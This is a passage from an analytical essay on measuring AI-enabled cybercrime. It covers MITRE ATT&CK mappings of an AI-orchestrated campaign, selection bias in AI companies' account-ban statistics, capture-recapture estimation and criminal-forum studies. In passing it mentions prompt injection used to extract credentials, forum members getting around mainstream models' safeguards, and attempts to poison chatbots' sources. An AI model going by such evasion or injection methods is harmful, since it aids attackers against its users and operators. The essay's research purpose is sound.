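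This argument about ATT&CK is sound, but the score of 100 doesn't add much to it. ARiES has no separate part for orchestration. If its three parts are added together, GTG-1002 needed full marks on all of them, including the skill grade and the consequences for its victims, which included government bodies. Using an agent can't have set it apart, because 80% of the accounts used Claude Code. A less skilled attacker with the same scaffolding and no victims would have scored lower. The highest-risk case in the study was therefore also a highly skilled one, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that skill no longer separates dangerous attackers from the rest.

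MITRE's own list of the techniques in this campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, shows both what ATT&CK leaves out and how much a mapping depends on who makes it. The list has 26 entries, and the descriptions of 23 mention Claude Code, but the IDs don't. Someone who searched only the IDs would find scanning, stolen passwords and data collection, and couldn't tell that a model had done most of the work.

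The list also contains none of the three techniques that Guru and colleagues treated as signs of the group's hands-on work: logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting flaws in services on a network, and packing up stolen data. MITRE's summary mentions lateral movement, but no entry on the list belongs to that tactic. By MITRE's list, the most dangerous attacker in the study would not count as having used AI for lateral movement, the study's strongest marker of risk. MITRE relied on Anthropic's published account, while Anthropic had the full records, and MITRE used a newer version of the catalogue. Even so, two careful teams differed this much over one famous case, so small changes in the shares of particular techniques across 832 less famous ones deserve caution.

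Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing ATT&CK tactics. These would cover behaviour such as running a whole sequence of steps without a person, changing course in response to what the attacker finds, and choosing targets autonomously. Anthropic is discussing the proposal with MITRE.

New categories for AI agents would be hard to define. WannaCry spread from computer to computer in 2017 without anyone giving it orders, and nobody would call it an AI agent, so a useful category would have to depend on whether the program made choices that its programmers had not written down in advance. The categories would also be hard to apply, because a victim, unlike an AI company, usually can't tell whether a person or a model sent a command. Very high speed is a hint, but ordinary scripts are fast too. The new categories might therefore work well in AI companies' threat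 reports but remain blank in most other investigations.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a tool, Attack Flow, that turns evidence from an incident into connected flows, according to the center's *Blog Posts* page. Using it would restore the order of events that a list of IDs loses, but analysts would still need a way to mark which decisions a model had made.

### How ATT&CK changed for AI in 2026

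MITRE's ATT&CK framework already had a sub-technique for obtaining access to AI tools. Version 19, released in April 2026, added entries for generating content and for querying public AI services, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). The examples in MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* are Kimsuky and APT42, hacking groups linked to North Korea and Iran respectively, which used language models to research people and organisations to target. MITRE notes that much of this activity happens where the target can't see it. AI companies' reports are therefore likely to remain the main source of information on this technique.

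Version 20, in October, added more AI techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Rees's list of new techniques includes two for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker gives an AI system instructions its owner would not want it to follow. GTG-50020, the criminal who tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing its credentials, used a method of this kind. But the prompt injection entries are about attacks on AI, which MITRE also covers in a separate catalogue called ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes that catalogue's recent expansion. The number of tactics in the Enterprise matrix stayed at 15 between April and October, so MITRE has not yet added orchestration as a tactic.

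Another change will make Anthropic's figures harder to compare with later ones. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April records that version 19 split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth, for hiding, and Defense Impairment, for disabling protection. Anthropic published its results five weeks later using the old version, in which Defense Evasion was the most common tactic, found in 84.4% of accounts. The technique Impair Defenses, used by 54.9% of accounts, no longer has the same ID. A second study using the current version would show both categories at zero, and Anthropic would have to reclassify the original 832 accounts before anyone could tell whether attackers had changed their methods.

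## Who is missing from account-ban data

Reclassifying Anthropic's 832 accounts under the current version of ATT&CK would make the labels consistent, but it would not add the offenders missing from the data. Criminologists have long had the same problem with police figures, and they call unrecorded crime the *dark figure*.

### An old problem with police figures

*On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) describes a dispute over crime statistics. Realists wanted the statistics to cover as much as possible of the crime that really takes place. Institutionalists thought that crime has a valid meaning only through society's organised responses to it, so in their view there was no truer count that official figures could miss. The paper concludes that the main question about any new way of revealing hidden crime is its "selective properties", meaning which crimes it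 reveals rather than how many.

Ban data are a new way to find crimes that police don't know about. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on where defenders get their information, the US Department of Justice found that law enforcement hears about only 15% of cybercrime. AI companies have found ransomware sellers and scam centres that might never have appeared in a police record, but these offenders aren't necessarily typical.

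In 1963, the sociologists Kitsuse and Cicourel went further, arguing that organisations produce crime rates, so researchers should explain the rates by what those organisations do. For example, a prosecutor who accepts a lesser charge in a plea deal changes the statistics without changing the crime. Wheeler took a more moderate position in *Criminal Statistics* (1967), treating a crime rate as the joint product of offenders, citizens who report them and police who respond. Wheeler gave the example of Los Angeles, where another researcher, Ronald Beattie, had attributed the high rate of recorded crime to an unusually efficient police force, not to unusually lawless residents.

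Anthropic's ban totals are hard to explain by offenders' behaviour alone. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second half. The total then rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Misuse is very unlikely to have fallen by more than a third, doubled and then grown almost eightfold. The stated grounds for a ban also changed. The two 2025 versions of the page mention only violations of the Usage Policy, while later versions add the terms of service and the rules on which countries may use Claude.

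On Kitsuse and Cicourel's view, these totals are mainly evidence about Anthropic. With Wheeler's approach, an analyst could also learn something about offenders, provided they can work out how much of a change in the totals came from the company.

An offender appears in an AI company's threat report only if they use AI and use that company's model. The company must also detect the misuse, close the account, have enough detail to analyse the case and choose to publish it. Each step leaves out some offenders, which distorts claims about how techniques spread if skilled and unskilled offenders are left out at different rates.

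### Offenders who use no AI, or another company's

Ban data leave out offenders who use no AI, so a reader who sees hundreds of cases may think a technique is common when only a tiny fraction of offenders use it. The data also leave out people who buy AI-written kits, which makes AI's reach look smaller than it is.

Offenders can also avoid AI companies by downloading an *open-weight* model, one whose files are available to anyone, and running it on their own computer. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found criminals at all skill levels exploring this option, mostly to avoid bans and keep their work private, but few were getting much out of it. The criminals estimated that a good private setup would cost between $5,000 and $50,000, and complained that the models made things up. One seller of attack tools concluded that running a model locally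 was "more of a burden than something productive". Check Point Research judged that commercial models were still more productive, even for people with openly malicious aims.

If that was right, ban data missed fairly few serious users for this reason in early 2026. It probably misses more now, because open-weight models have improved. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that researchers said China's embrace of such models was narrowing its capability gap with the United States. *How Durable* predicts that attackers will leave commercial services if open-weight models become roughly as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks do not need the best models.

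When users leave commercial models for open-weight ones, the effect on claims about how techniques spread depends on who leaves first. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that open-weight models speed up the work of expert users but can't yet run whole campaigns on request. If experts leave first, the remaining accounts will on average belong to less skilled people. A company could then see the share of unskilled users rise and wrongly conclude that a technique had spread to them. But novices whom commercial models refuse may also turn to small uncensored models, which would push the figures the other way.

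Private users are hard to count from outside. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan, conducted with the company Censys, for computers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so the scan could find only machines whose owners had opened them to the internet. It would miss careful criminals, who would keep the default setting.

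Some offenders use several companies' models. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS reconstructed the work from a copy of the hacker's working files. If the hacker had given each model a different part of the job, each company might have seen only a moderately worrying user. Adding the two companies' ban figures would also count this hacker twice.

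### Careful operators and shared accounts

The offenders whom investigators know best have often made a mistake. Check Point Research first attributed VoidLink, a sophisticated program for controlling other people's computers, to a coordinated team working over several months. The developer then accidentally exposed planning documents showing that one person had built a working version in under a week by directing an AI coding tool from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Analysts could not have learned this from the program itself, so without the developer's mistake they would probably still be crediting a team.

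AI companies have an advantage over Check Point Research here because they can read the prompts. But a careful operator can still make each request look innocent and keep the most incriminating work off the company's systems. If skilled offenders are better at this, ban data will overrepresent unskilled ones. On the other hand, companies look hardest for the most dangerous users, and someone giving commands inside a victim's network is more conspicuous than someone asking for help with a script. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, and the balance could change from year to year.

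Offenders may also share accounts with other people. Besides the trade in stolen access, there is a large market in *relays*, servers that pool many AI accounts and pass on their customers' requests, so that the AI company sees only the relay. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. In one group of 304 relays, the researchers counted over 4,000 connecting addresses in mainland China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay.

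Most relay customers probably just want a model that isn't sold where they live. But any offenders among them are hidden in other people's traffic, so the company may miss them or misread their activity. If a relay sent requests from 16 customers through one account, and each customer asked about a different attack technique, the account would look to the company like one person with a broad range of interests, much like the median account in Anthropic's study. Sharing accounts this way would also weaken any link between an account's apparent skill and the number of techniques it used. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the 832 accounts, if any, had several users.

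### Bans that catch the wrong people

Some people whom AI companies ban for cyber abuse are not offenders. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) describes people who used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to learn how their own devices worked, so that they could repair abandoned gadgets or remove advertising from their televisions. In autumn 2026, several of them received refusals, warnings or account restrictions, and a user who had worked on Samsung televisions reported a ban for "cyber abuse". OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that the company was fixing them. Some users told Koebler that they were moving to other models.

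Such mistakes are hard to avoid, because taking software apart looks much the same whether or not the person doing it is a criminal. Even a small error rate matters when innocent users greatly outnumber guilty ones. Suppose a million people use a model for security work and 1,000 of them are criminals. A detector that flags 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would produce 900 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones. About 15% of the people it flagged would be criminals, so the quality of the data would depend on how well investigators checked the alerts.

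Appeals are a poor measure of how often companies ban accounts wrongly. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of the 1.45 million bans. But someone with a wrongly closed account may open another or use a different company's model instead of appealing, and reviewers can repeat the original mistake. The totals also cover every kind of violation, so they don't show the error rate for security work.

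Wrongful bans would make criminal techniques seem to have spread further than they have. A hobbyist banned for using a good AI model to do technically advanced work on a television would look in the data like an unskilled criminal with expert abilities. A professional security researcher would look like a skilled criminal who caused no harm. Both cases would weaken the statistical link between skill and risk, and Anthropic's argument that skill matters less than it used to rests partly on that link being weak.

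The 832 accounts probably include far fewer wrongful bans than the overall bans do, because Anthropic knew enough about each account to summarise what its user was doing. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic now directs security professionals whose work could serve attack or defence to a verification programme, so that they can keep using its models. Later data may therefore contain even fewer wrongful bans, but the make-up of the banned group would also change, even if offenders did nothing differently.

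Companies also respond to some violations with a warning or suspension instead of a ban. If they do this mainly in minor cases, the accounts they ban will on average be more dangerous than all the accounts they detect.

### Accounts that leave enough detail

Anthropic's study included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify. People who used Claude for a long time or let it act as an agent created fuller records, so they were more likely to be included than people who asked for one program, copied it and left, or people Anthropic stopped quickly.

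The effect could grow without any change in who commits crimes. As people in general switch from asking a chatbot for code to letting an agent run it, AI providers will have records of more offenders working inside victims' networks. An attacker who in 2024 would have copied a script from a chat window and run it privately might by 2026 have an agent run it. The provider would then have much better evidence of a live attack, even if the attack itself were identical.

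Better safeguards could make dangerous users look rarer in account-ban data than they are among the people who try to misuse AI. Anthropic now blocks some prohibited requests to its most capable models as they arrive, and a user stopped at the first request may never do enough for an analyst to classify.

### Choosing which cases to publish

Case studies go through one more selection step than aggregate studies such as Anthropic's, because someone has to decide which cases are worth writing up. Security companies have been making these choices for much longer than AI companies have, and researchers have measured some of the results.

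*A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) examined 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018 to find out how often they covered attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities. Security companies wrote 629 of the reports, and independent research centres wrote the other 71. The paper argues that companies publish reports largely to attract customers, so they favour attacks with an unusual method, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker. Activists can rarely pay for expensive protection, and attackers can often break into their accounts with ordinary methods.

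| Security companies' reports, 2009–2018 | Number | Share of 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about attacks on civil society | 22 | 3.5% |
| Civil society as a secondary subject | 30 | 4.8% |
| Mention civil society in passing | 30 | 4.8% |
| No discussion of civil society | 547 | 87.0% |

These figures alone don't prove a bias, because nobody knows what share of all attacks are on civil society. The study's best evidence concerns APT28, a Russian military hacking group. The research centre Citizen Lab found that 21% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns belonged to civil society, and the company SecureWorks put the share at 36% in another. Yet of the 57 company reports on APT28, 15 mentioned civil society and only two made it a priority.

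Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that independent centres are also biased, since they set out to study civil society. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that "we do not know how much is missing", because no one has a more objective collection of attacks to compare against.

*The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger collection of 13,308 reports published over two decades. The researchers used a language model to extract the attackers, victims, motives and techniques from each report, and experts who checked a sample of 100 found the results about 94% accurate. They then used the *Jaccard index* to compare what different publishers had reported. The index is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both, so identical lists score 100%.

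Publishers' reports overlapped little, by an average of 1.3% across all publishers and 23.4% among the 30 most prolific. For the 100 attackers who appeared most often, the best single publisher typically supplied less than 30% of what all publishers together reported, and it took more than 14 publishers to get close to the full amount. Even the full amount includes only what someone published, so it leaves out any attacks that everyone missed.

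Some of the disagreement may not be real, because security companies give the same hacking group different names, and any names the researchers failed to match would lower the measured overlap. Their collection was also incomplete. When they checked several leading publishers' output for 2021, they had only 58% of the relevant reports. Still, an analyst who relied on one publisher would get a very incomplete picture, and AI companies' misuse reports come from only a handful of publishers.

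AI companies observe the offender rather than the victim, so they have less reason than security companies to focus on wealthy victims. OpenAI's reports, for example, cover many scams against ordinary people. But like security companies, AI companies prefer to report unusual methods and have something to sell. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, by the research firm Forrester, describes AI companies' misuse reports as partly marketing, intended to show that the company detected and stopped the activity. Forrester still thinks security teams should read them, since only AI companies can see this activity.

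Companies prefer to publish novel cases, which can make a technique look more or less widespread than it is. An unskilled person doing something that used to require an expert is novel, so such people will be over-represented in case studies. Once many unskilled people are doing it, companies may stop publishing examples, and the technique would seem to disappear from the reports just as it became common. Companies also emphasize the operations they stopped, so readers learn less about the ones they didn't stop, which presumably include many of the most competent.

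### Could selection alone explain the rise?

A simple formula shows how far these steps could distort Anthropic's figures. Let *p* be the true share of high-risk people among those who use AI for computer crime. Let d₁ be the chance that a high-risk person enters the data, and d₂ the chance that a low-risk person does. Then

observed share = d₁p / (d₁p + d₂(1 − p))

If high-risk people are as likely to be banned as others, their share of the banned accounts matches their true share. If they are more likely to be banned, the data exaggerate their share.

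The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the share with a property divided by the share without it:

observed odds = (d₁/d₂) × true odds

In Anthropic's study, 33.5% of the accounts scored medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56.1% in the second. The odds of an account scoring that high rose by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.50 (33.5/66.5) to 1.28 (56.1/43.9). The same rise would appear with no change in the population if the detection rate for high-risk people, divided by the rate for low-risk people, grew by a factor of 2.5. For example, Anthropic might have caught 10% of both groups in the first half, then 25% of the high-risk people and 10% of the low-risk ones in the second.

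A constant bias can't produce a rise like this. Suppose high-risk people were three times as likely as others to enter the data throughout the year. The true shares would then be about 14% and 30%, much lower than the published ones, but the odds would still have risen by a factor of 2.5. The error in the trend depends on how much the bias changed. The table shows what the true second-half share would be for different changes in d₁/d₂ if the first-half figure was correct.

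| Change in d₁/d₂ between the half-years | True share in the second half | True rise from 33.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 71.9% | 38.4 points |
| None | 56.1% | 22.6 points |
| 1.25 times as high | 50.6% | 17.1 points |
| 1.5 times as high | 46.0% | 12.5 points |
| Twice as high | 39.0% | 5.5 points |
| 2.54 times as high | 33.5% | None |

Several smaller changes could together produce a factor of 2.5. To enter the study, a person had to choose Claude, and Anthropic had to detect them, close the account and have enough detail about the case. Because d₁ and d₂ are each the product of the chances at these four steps, changes at each step multiply. If each step became 26% more favourable to including high-risk people, the combined effect would be 1.26⁴, or about 2.5.

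The table's first row represents the opposite possibility, that dangerous users became harder to catch or moved to private models, which would make the true rise larger than the published one. Chance is a poor explanation for a difference of 22.6 percentage points. If the accounts were split about evenly between the two half-years, random variation would typically move the difference by three or four points.

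Anthropic acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise. For that to happen, detection would have had to improve more for high-risk users than for others, because an equal improvement for everyone would not have changed the share. This is plausible, since a company naturally directs its effort at the people who worry it most. If Anthropic adjusted its classifiers in response to the study only after the study period, the changes could not have affected the published rise, but they will make the next year's figures hard to compare with it.

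Guru and colleagues had other reasons for thinking the rise was real, chiefly the shift towards work inside networks, including by people of low and moderate skill. A real change would produce that pattern in the data, but so would a detector that had improved at recognising activity inside networks.

The unchanged median of 16 techniques per account supports Anthropic's view somewhat better. The median would probably have risen if the company had begun to collect much richer records, or to catch mainly people with long and varied histories. However, Anthropic's detectors could have begun to recognise different kinds of activity without changing the median.

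Stronger models could also have raised the scores, so the published rise is only weak evidence of how much the wider population of offenders had changed.

### Fixed detectors and random audits

Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by applying the same detector to both halves of the year. It could run its current detector on stored records from 2025, or keep an old one and run it alongside each new version. If the rise appeared with both detectors, better detection would be a much less likely explanation. The company would also have to use the same version of Claude to grade every user's skill, since a newer model might grade differently.

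This would still miss people who had left for another model. Offenders also adapt to a detector that doesn't change, so it may miss more of them each month, starting with the careful ones. And the records may no longer exist if the company deletes users' conversations after a set period.

Random audits of unflagged accounts would reveal offenders whom every detector had missed. Suppose a company's detectors have caught 1,000 offenders among people doing security work and left a million accounts unflagged. Investigators review 5,000 of the unflagged accounts at random and find five offenders. Each reviewed account represents 200 unflagged ones, so the detectors probably missed about 1,000 offenders and caught about half of the total.

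With only five cases, the estimate is very uncertain. The number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 2,300, which means the detectors caught between 30% and 75% of offenders. Five cases are also too few to split into high-risk and low-risk groups, so investigators could not usefully estimate d₁ and d₂ separately. For that they would need a far larger sample, or they could review more of the accounts that came close to triggering a detector and correct for having oversampled them. The review also raises a privacy problem, because investigators, or an outside auditor, would be reading the conversations of thousands of people whom nobody suspected of anything.

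### Estimating the number nobody caught

Companies could also compare their lists of offenders to estimate how many offenders there are in total. *How Durable* recommends that governments set up an exchange to combine signals from AI companies, cloud platforms and others. Besides helping to catch people, the exchange could supply data for *capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals live in an area.

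Suppose company A has identified 200 offenders and company B 150, and 30 people are on both lists. Company A has therefore identified 30 of B's 150, or 20%. If A is equally good at identifying the people B missed, its 200 offenders are 20% of the total, which must be about 1,000. Together the companies have identified 320 different people, so about 680 remain unidentified.

The same comparison could also measure the bias. Suppose 30 of company B's 150 offenders are high-risk, and A has caught 12 of those 30 (40%) and 18 of the other 120 (15%). A's d₁/d₂ is then about 2.7. Readers of Anthropic's study need to know whether this ratio is changing, and repeating the comparison every six months would show that.

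A single company can use a related formula, *Chao's lower bound*, named after the statistician Anne Chao, if it knows how often it has caught each person. Let f₁ be the number of people it has caught exactly once and f₂ the number it has caught exactly twice. The number it has never caught is at least

f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose a company has banned 500 people, 400 of them once, 80 twice and 20 more often. Since most of them were caught only once, many others have probably never been caught. The company has missed at least 400²/(2 × 80), or 1,000 people, so there are at least 1,500 in all.

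The formula assumes that catches happen at random and independently. If everyone is equally easy to catch, it gives the actual number missed. If some people are harder to catch than others, it gives a minimum, because the people who are hardest to catch mostly never appear in the data. That makes it attractive for studying crime, where offenders differ a great deal in how easy they are to catch.

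Bans, however, break the method's assumptions. Closing an account is meant to stop its owner from returning, whereas releasing a marked bird usually isn't a barrier to its return. If some people give up after a first ban or come back better disguised, f₂ will be too small and the estimate too high, so it is no longer a minimum. If the company watches for banned users and catches returning ones more easily, f₂ will be too large and the estimate too low. The simple method also assumes a fixed population, but offenders start and stop during the year.

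Failing to recognise people is just as serious. If the company in the example doesn't realise that 40 of the 80 people it banned twice had returned under new names, it counts them as 80 separate people, each banned once. That makes f₁ 480 and f₂ 40, and raises the supposed minimum number missed from 1,000 to 2,880. Stolen accounts and relays make this sort of mistake likely, and can also cause the opposite one, where a company counts many people as a single offender.

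Comparing two companies' lists gives too low an estimate of missed offenders if the companies exchange tips, because they will catch many of the same people. The estimate will be too high if offenders tend to stick to one model, or if each company is good at spotting different crimes, because few people will appear on both lists. Suarez-Roman and colleagues found little overlap between security publishers, which could mean that a vast number of attacks remain unseen, or that publishers specialise and use different names for the same groups.

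A company could avoid the effects of the ban by running two independently designed detectors on the same records and comparing their results before it closes any accounts. Both detectors would probably catch the most careless offenders, so the comparison would still underestimate the number missed. It would also leave out anyone who runs a model privately, because an AI company's detectors can't catch them.

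## What criminal forums and crime figures show

Researchers have looked for AI's effect on crime in posts on criminal forums and in victims' complaints to the authorities. Both sources cover some offenders whom AI companies never see.

### Curiosity in early 2025

Dupont and colleagues worked with Flare Systems, a security company that copies posts from about 170 cybercrime forums and employs one of the three researchers. They used Flare's AI search tool to look for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025, which returned 12,707 threads. After checking a summary of each, they kept 163 threads, containing 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums. They left out bare lists of AI tools and schemes that promised automatic profits from cryptocurrency. They also left out threads about making pornography or fake sexual images of real people, although this use of AI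 had clearly spread.

They then labelled the threads by theme. The published percentages correspond to 250 labels, because a thread could have more than one.

| Theme | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing mainstream AI products | 61 | 24.4% |
| Buying and selling criminal AI tools | 57 | 22.8% |
| Doubts and worries about AI | 44 | 17.6% |
| New criminal uses | 38 | 15.2% |
| Curiosity | 30 | 12.0% |
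| Learning | 20 | 8.0% |

Members mentioned ChatGPT in 32 of the 61 threads on mainstream products, DeepSeek in 17 and Claude in 12. They liked models they could run at home because these were private and had fewer restrictions, but several complained that they were much weaker than commercial models. Members proposed new uses such as rehearsing a scam call with a chatbot, coaching call-centre staff in real time, and having an agent negotiate with ransomware victims. Dupont and colleagues thought AI had more potential in fraud than in writing malware, where members complained of poor code.

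Experienced members assumed that AI companies were watching. One told others to treat each new chat as if they had been "summoned to the police station". But only eight of the 250 labels concerned this kind of risk, so the study gives little idea of how many offenders the risk deters.

Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity. Interest was growing, though. In March 2025, members of Exploit.in, one of the more exclusive forums, asked for an AI section, and the administrators created one.

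### Three years of forum threads

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Many had little to do with AI because the search terms also included "model".

They read 3,203 of these threads, including 300 chosen at random and another 300 from across the topics that a computer program had identified. A small language model selected the other 2,603 as being about "vibe coding" (having AI write software from plain-language requests) or using AI to hack in the same way.

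About 80% of the threads the model picked were relevant, but it almost always got the finer categories wrong. For example, it classified 106 threads as describing how AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. The researchers discarded this count, which could have served as a measure of uplift, after reading the threads. The model's selection made up 81% of everything they read, and they found that it gave a misleading picture of the forums because it consisted largely of long discussions about coding. The random threads were more representative but could easily miss rare events. If none of 300 random threads mentions something, it could still appear in up to about 1% of all threads, which here would be nearly 1,000.

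Novices got little from AI coding tools, and ready-made scripts usually served them better. People who could already program saved time, mostly by asking a chatbot about errors they would otherwise have looked up, and much of their work with it was for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw. When one member posted a recipe for hiding malware with AI, another replied that security analysts would have little work to do if criminals now worked this way.

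AI was more useful in businesses that already depended on volume. Some forum members made money from advertising on websites by pushing the sites up Google's search rankings. Their income had fallen, partly because Google now answers many questions itself with AI summaries, so they used AI to produce more pages. Others sold AI-written e-books, often earning a few hundred dollars a week. In romance scams, members used AI to write messages, clone voices and make fake photographs that would pass a website's identity checks. One described answering victims with a cloned voice and, in special cases, a faked video call.

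Most of these schemes still took a lot of human work. Members rewrote AI text so that Google wouldn't penalise it, and added delays to their social media bots to make them look human.

### The Stand-Alone Complex and Vibercrime

Before looking at the posts, Hughes and colleagues described two extreme outcomes to compare them with. In one, the *Stand-Alone Complex*, named after a Japanese science-fiction series, AI agents run most of a criminal business, and one person can buy the whole operation as a package. Some human labour remains, because the tools break and the police and technology companies fight back. Automation lets each gang grow until infected computers and ways to receive payments run short, so gangs compete harder for them.

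In *Vibercrime*, criminals use AI for coding and simple administration, and their businesses otherwise stay much the same. Skilled people work somewhat faster but spend some of the time they save checking the results. One programmer can look after more projects, so a gang needs fewer staff. Beginners can enter more easily, which causes the glut of poor products.

Hughes and colleagues found weak signs of both. Coding assistants had become a minor convenience, as Vibercrime would suggest, but they had not brought the expected crowd of beginners. The nearest thing to the Stand-Alone Complex was the automation of websites and fake accounts, which was well under way before ChatGPT. Some forum members had begun to use these networks to influence chatbots' answers. One claimed to own more than 30% of the sources ChatGPT used to answer questions on a particular subject, although this had not yet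 brought any visitors.

### WormGPT and its imitators

WormGPT appeared on a hacking forum in 2023, and its seller offered it as an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT. News reports and security companies' marketing made it the best-known criminal chatbot, and products with similar names followed, such as FraudGPT and DarkGPT.

Lin and colleagues studied this trade in 2023 and published the results in *Malla* (2024). A typical seller put a simple website or chat window in front of a commercial model or an uncensored open one and advertised it on underground markets. Customers paid to have it write malicious code, phishing emails or scam web pages. Hughes and colleagues report that the 212 services in the study ran on only eight underlying systems. A count of criminal AI products therefore greatly exaggerates the variety of technology behind them. For the same reason, a single AI company could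 sometimes shut down many services at once, unless they ran on a model that anyone can download.

Customers gradually found out how little they were buying. The developers of one much-publicised tool, which Hughes and colleagues don't name, admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said it ran on GPT-J, a free model, and that anyone could get equally good results without them. In 2025, a member of another forum said that WormGPT had been a go-between that passed customers' questions to ChatGPT, and that its author had left after the journalist Brian Krebs identified them. Others feared such tools would steal from their users. One pointed out that the seller of an AI calling service could secretly receive every password its customers obtained.

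Discussion of these products fell from early 2024, although sellers kept advertising new ones. Members turned to getting around the safeguards of mainstream models, but from late 2024 they complained that their methods usually stopped working within days. By 2025, members were still naming products that had disappeared. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI tools in 50 threads, and members mentioned 21 of them only once or twice. Some posts only asked whether a tool existed.

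News of WormGPT spread widely, but criminals hardly took it up as a working technique. Hughes and colleagues think that much of the talk was a shared pastime, like swapping stories about hacking. They also think mainstream models' safeguards had some effect, because working ways around them had become scarce and short-lived. They note that sellers charged for fake sexual images made with unrestricted AI, which suggests that most people couldn't easily make such images themselves. They suggest that researchers could track the price of these services to measure safeguards over time, since weaker safeguards should make the services cheaper.

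### What changed on the forums in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. The extra seven months added 77,395 threads, or about 11,000 a month, up from about 2,600. If they collected both sets in the same way, threads containing AI-related words had become about four times as common. Some of the increase may come from AI-written filler, which forum members had been complaining about since at least 2024.

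The researchers read 575 threads from the extended collection. The new material showed the surge in coding with Claude and the complaints from people who couldn't make money from what they built. It also seems to have changed the researchers' emphasis. In the peer-reviewed version, presented in June 2026, Hughes and colleagues write that even complaining about the rise of the "Vibercriminal" may overstate the disruption. A later revision leaves this out of its summary and describes AI as an intensification and scaling up of cybercrime-as-a-service "rather than a rupture", with the disruptive uses mainly in logistics and automation.

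*AI in the underground*, from the security company Sophos, describes forum posts from the first months of 2026. Its research team saw more offers to hire or work with AI specialists from January onwards, which suggests that some offenders would rather pay for the skill than learn it. In March, a well-regarded member launched Leak Bazaar, a market for stolen company data that supposedly uses machine learning to pick out the valuable files. RUSI's commentary predicted that this kind of use would matter first for ransomware. In April, another seller advertised a version of the intrusion toolkit Cobalt Strike with a connection to Claude.

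Sophos did not test any of these products, and it notes that sellers use AI as a marketing label. It also found that only a limited number of offenders had built generative AI into their methods for deceiving people. The posts therefore show a growing market for AI services, but not whether the services work.

Descriptions of tools can spread within a day. On 9 April, someone posted on X about a program for hiding malware, with a link to its code. The next day, the administrator of a criminal forum described the same program in nearly identical words and claimed to have refined it with Claude Code. Criminals were using EternalBlue about three weeks after it leaked, but in this case only the description is known to have spread.

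### What silence on a forum means

Anyone could join the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. Dupont and colleagues included some forums that vet their members, and 73 of their 163 threads came from two of these, XSS and Exploit.in. Neither study covers private groups, where more professional gangs are likely to work. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that many people may have moved from forums to Telegram, Discord and YouTube.

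Some forum members are undercover police or security analysts, who have to post regularly to be believed, and nobody knows how many of the messages in either study are theirs. Sellers exaggerate what AI can do, while established programmers have reason to disparage it. One member who had called AI-written malware poor wondered whether this was just an attempt to "protect my job".

The hardest problem with forum evidence is that successful offenders may keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues answer that if AI gave criminals a real advantage, someone would be selling it, and guides, tools and paid help would appear on the forums, as they did for earlier techniques. This argument is good when a technique is hard to use or depends on a product that people can't easily get elsewhere, but it is weaker for ordinary commercial AI. When members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others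 usually told them to use the AI companies' own tools, so nobody needed a market for such bots and none developed.

Hughes and colleagues found that forum threads about producing articles with AI peaked early and then declined steadily, and they suggest that members stopped discussing the method because it had begun to work. The same could be true of other uses. A lack of discussion is therefore better evidence that there is no market in AI-run intrusion than that no individuals carry out such intrusions with software they downloaded for free.

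### A break in the trend after ChatGPT

Crime figures could reveal an effect that offenders don't talk about. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for one in two public databases. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses used for malicious activity, such as sending spam or attacking servers. Luu and Samuel recovered 464,190,074 reported addresses from archived copies of the site, covering January 2022 to October 2023. They also used 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from Chainabuse, covering January 2021 to October 2023.

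They analysed each set of weekly figures with an *interrupted time series*, which fits one straight line before an event and another after it:

reports = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since the event

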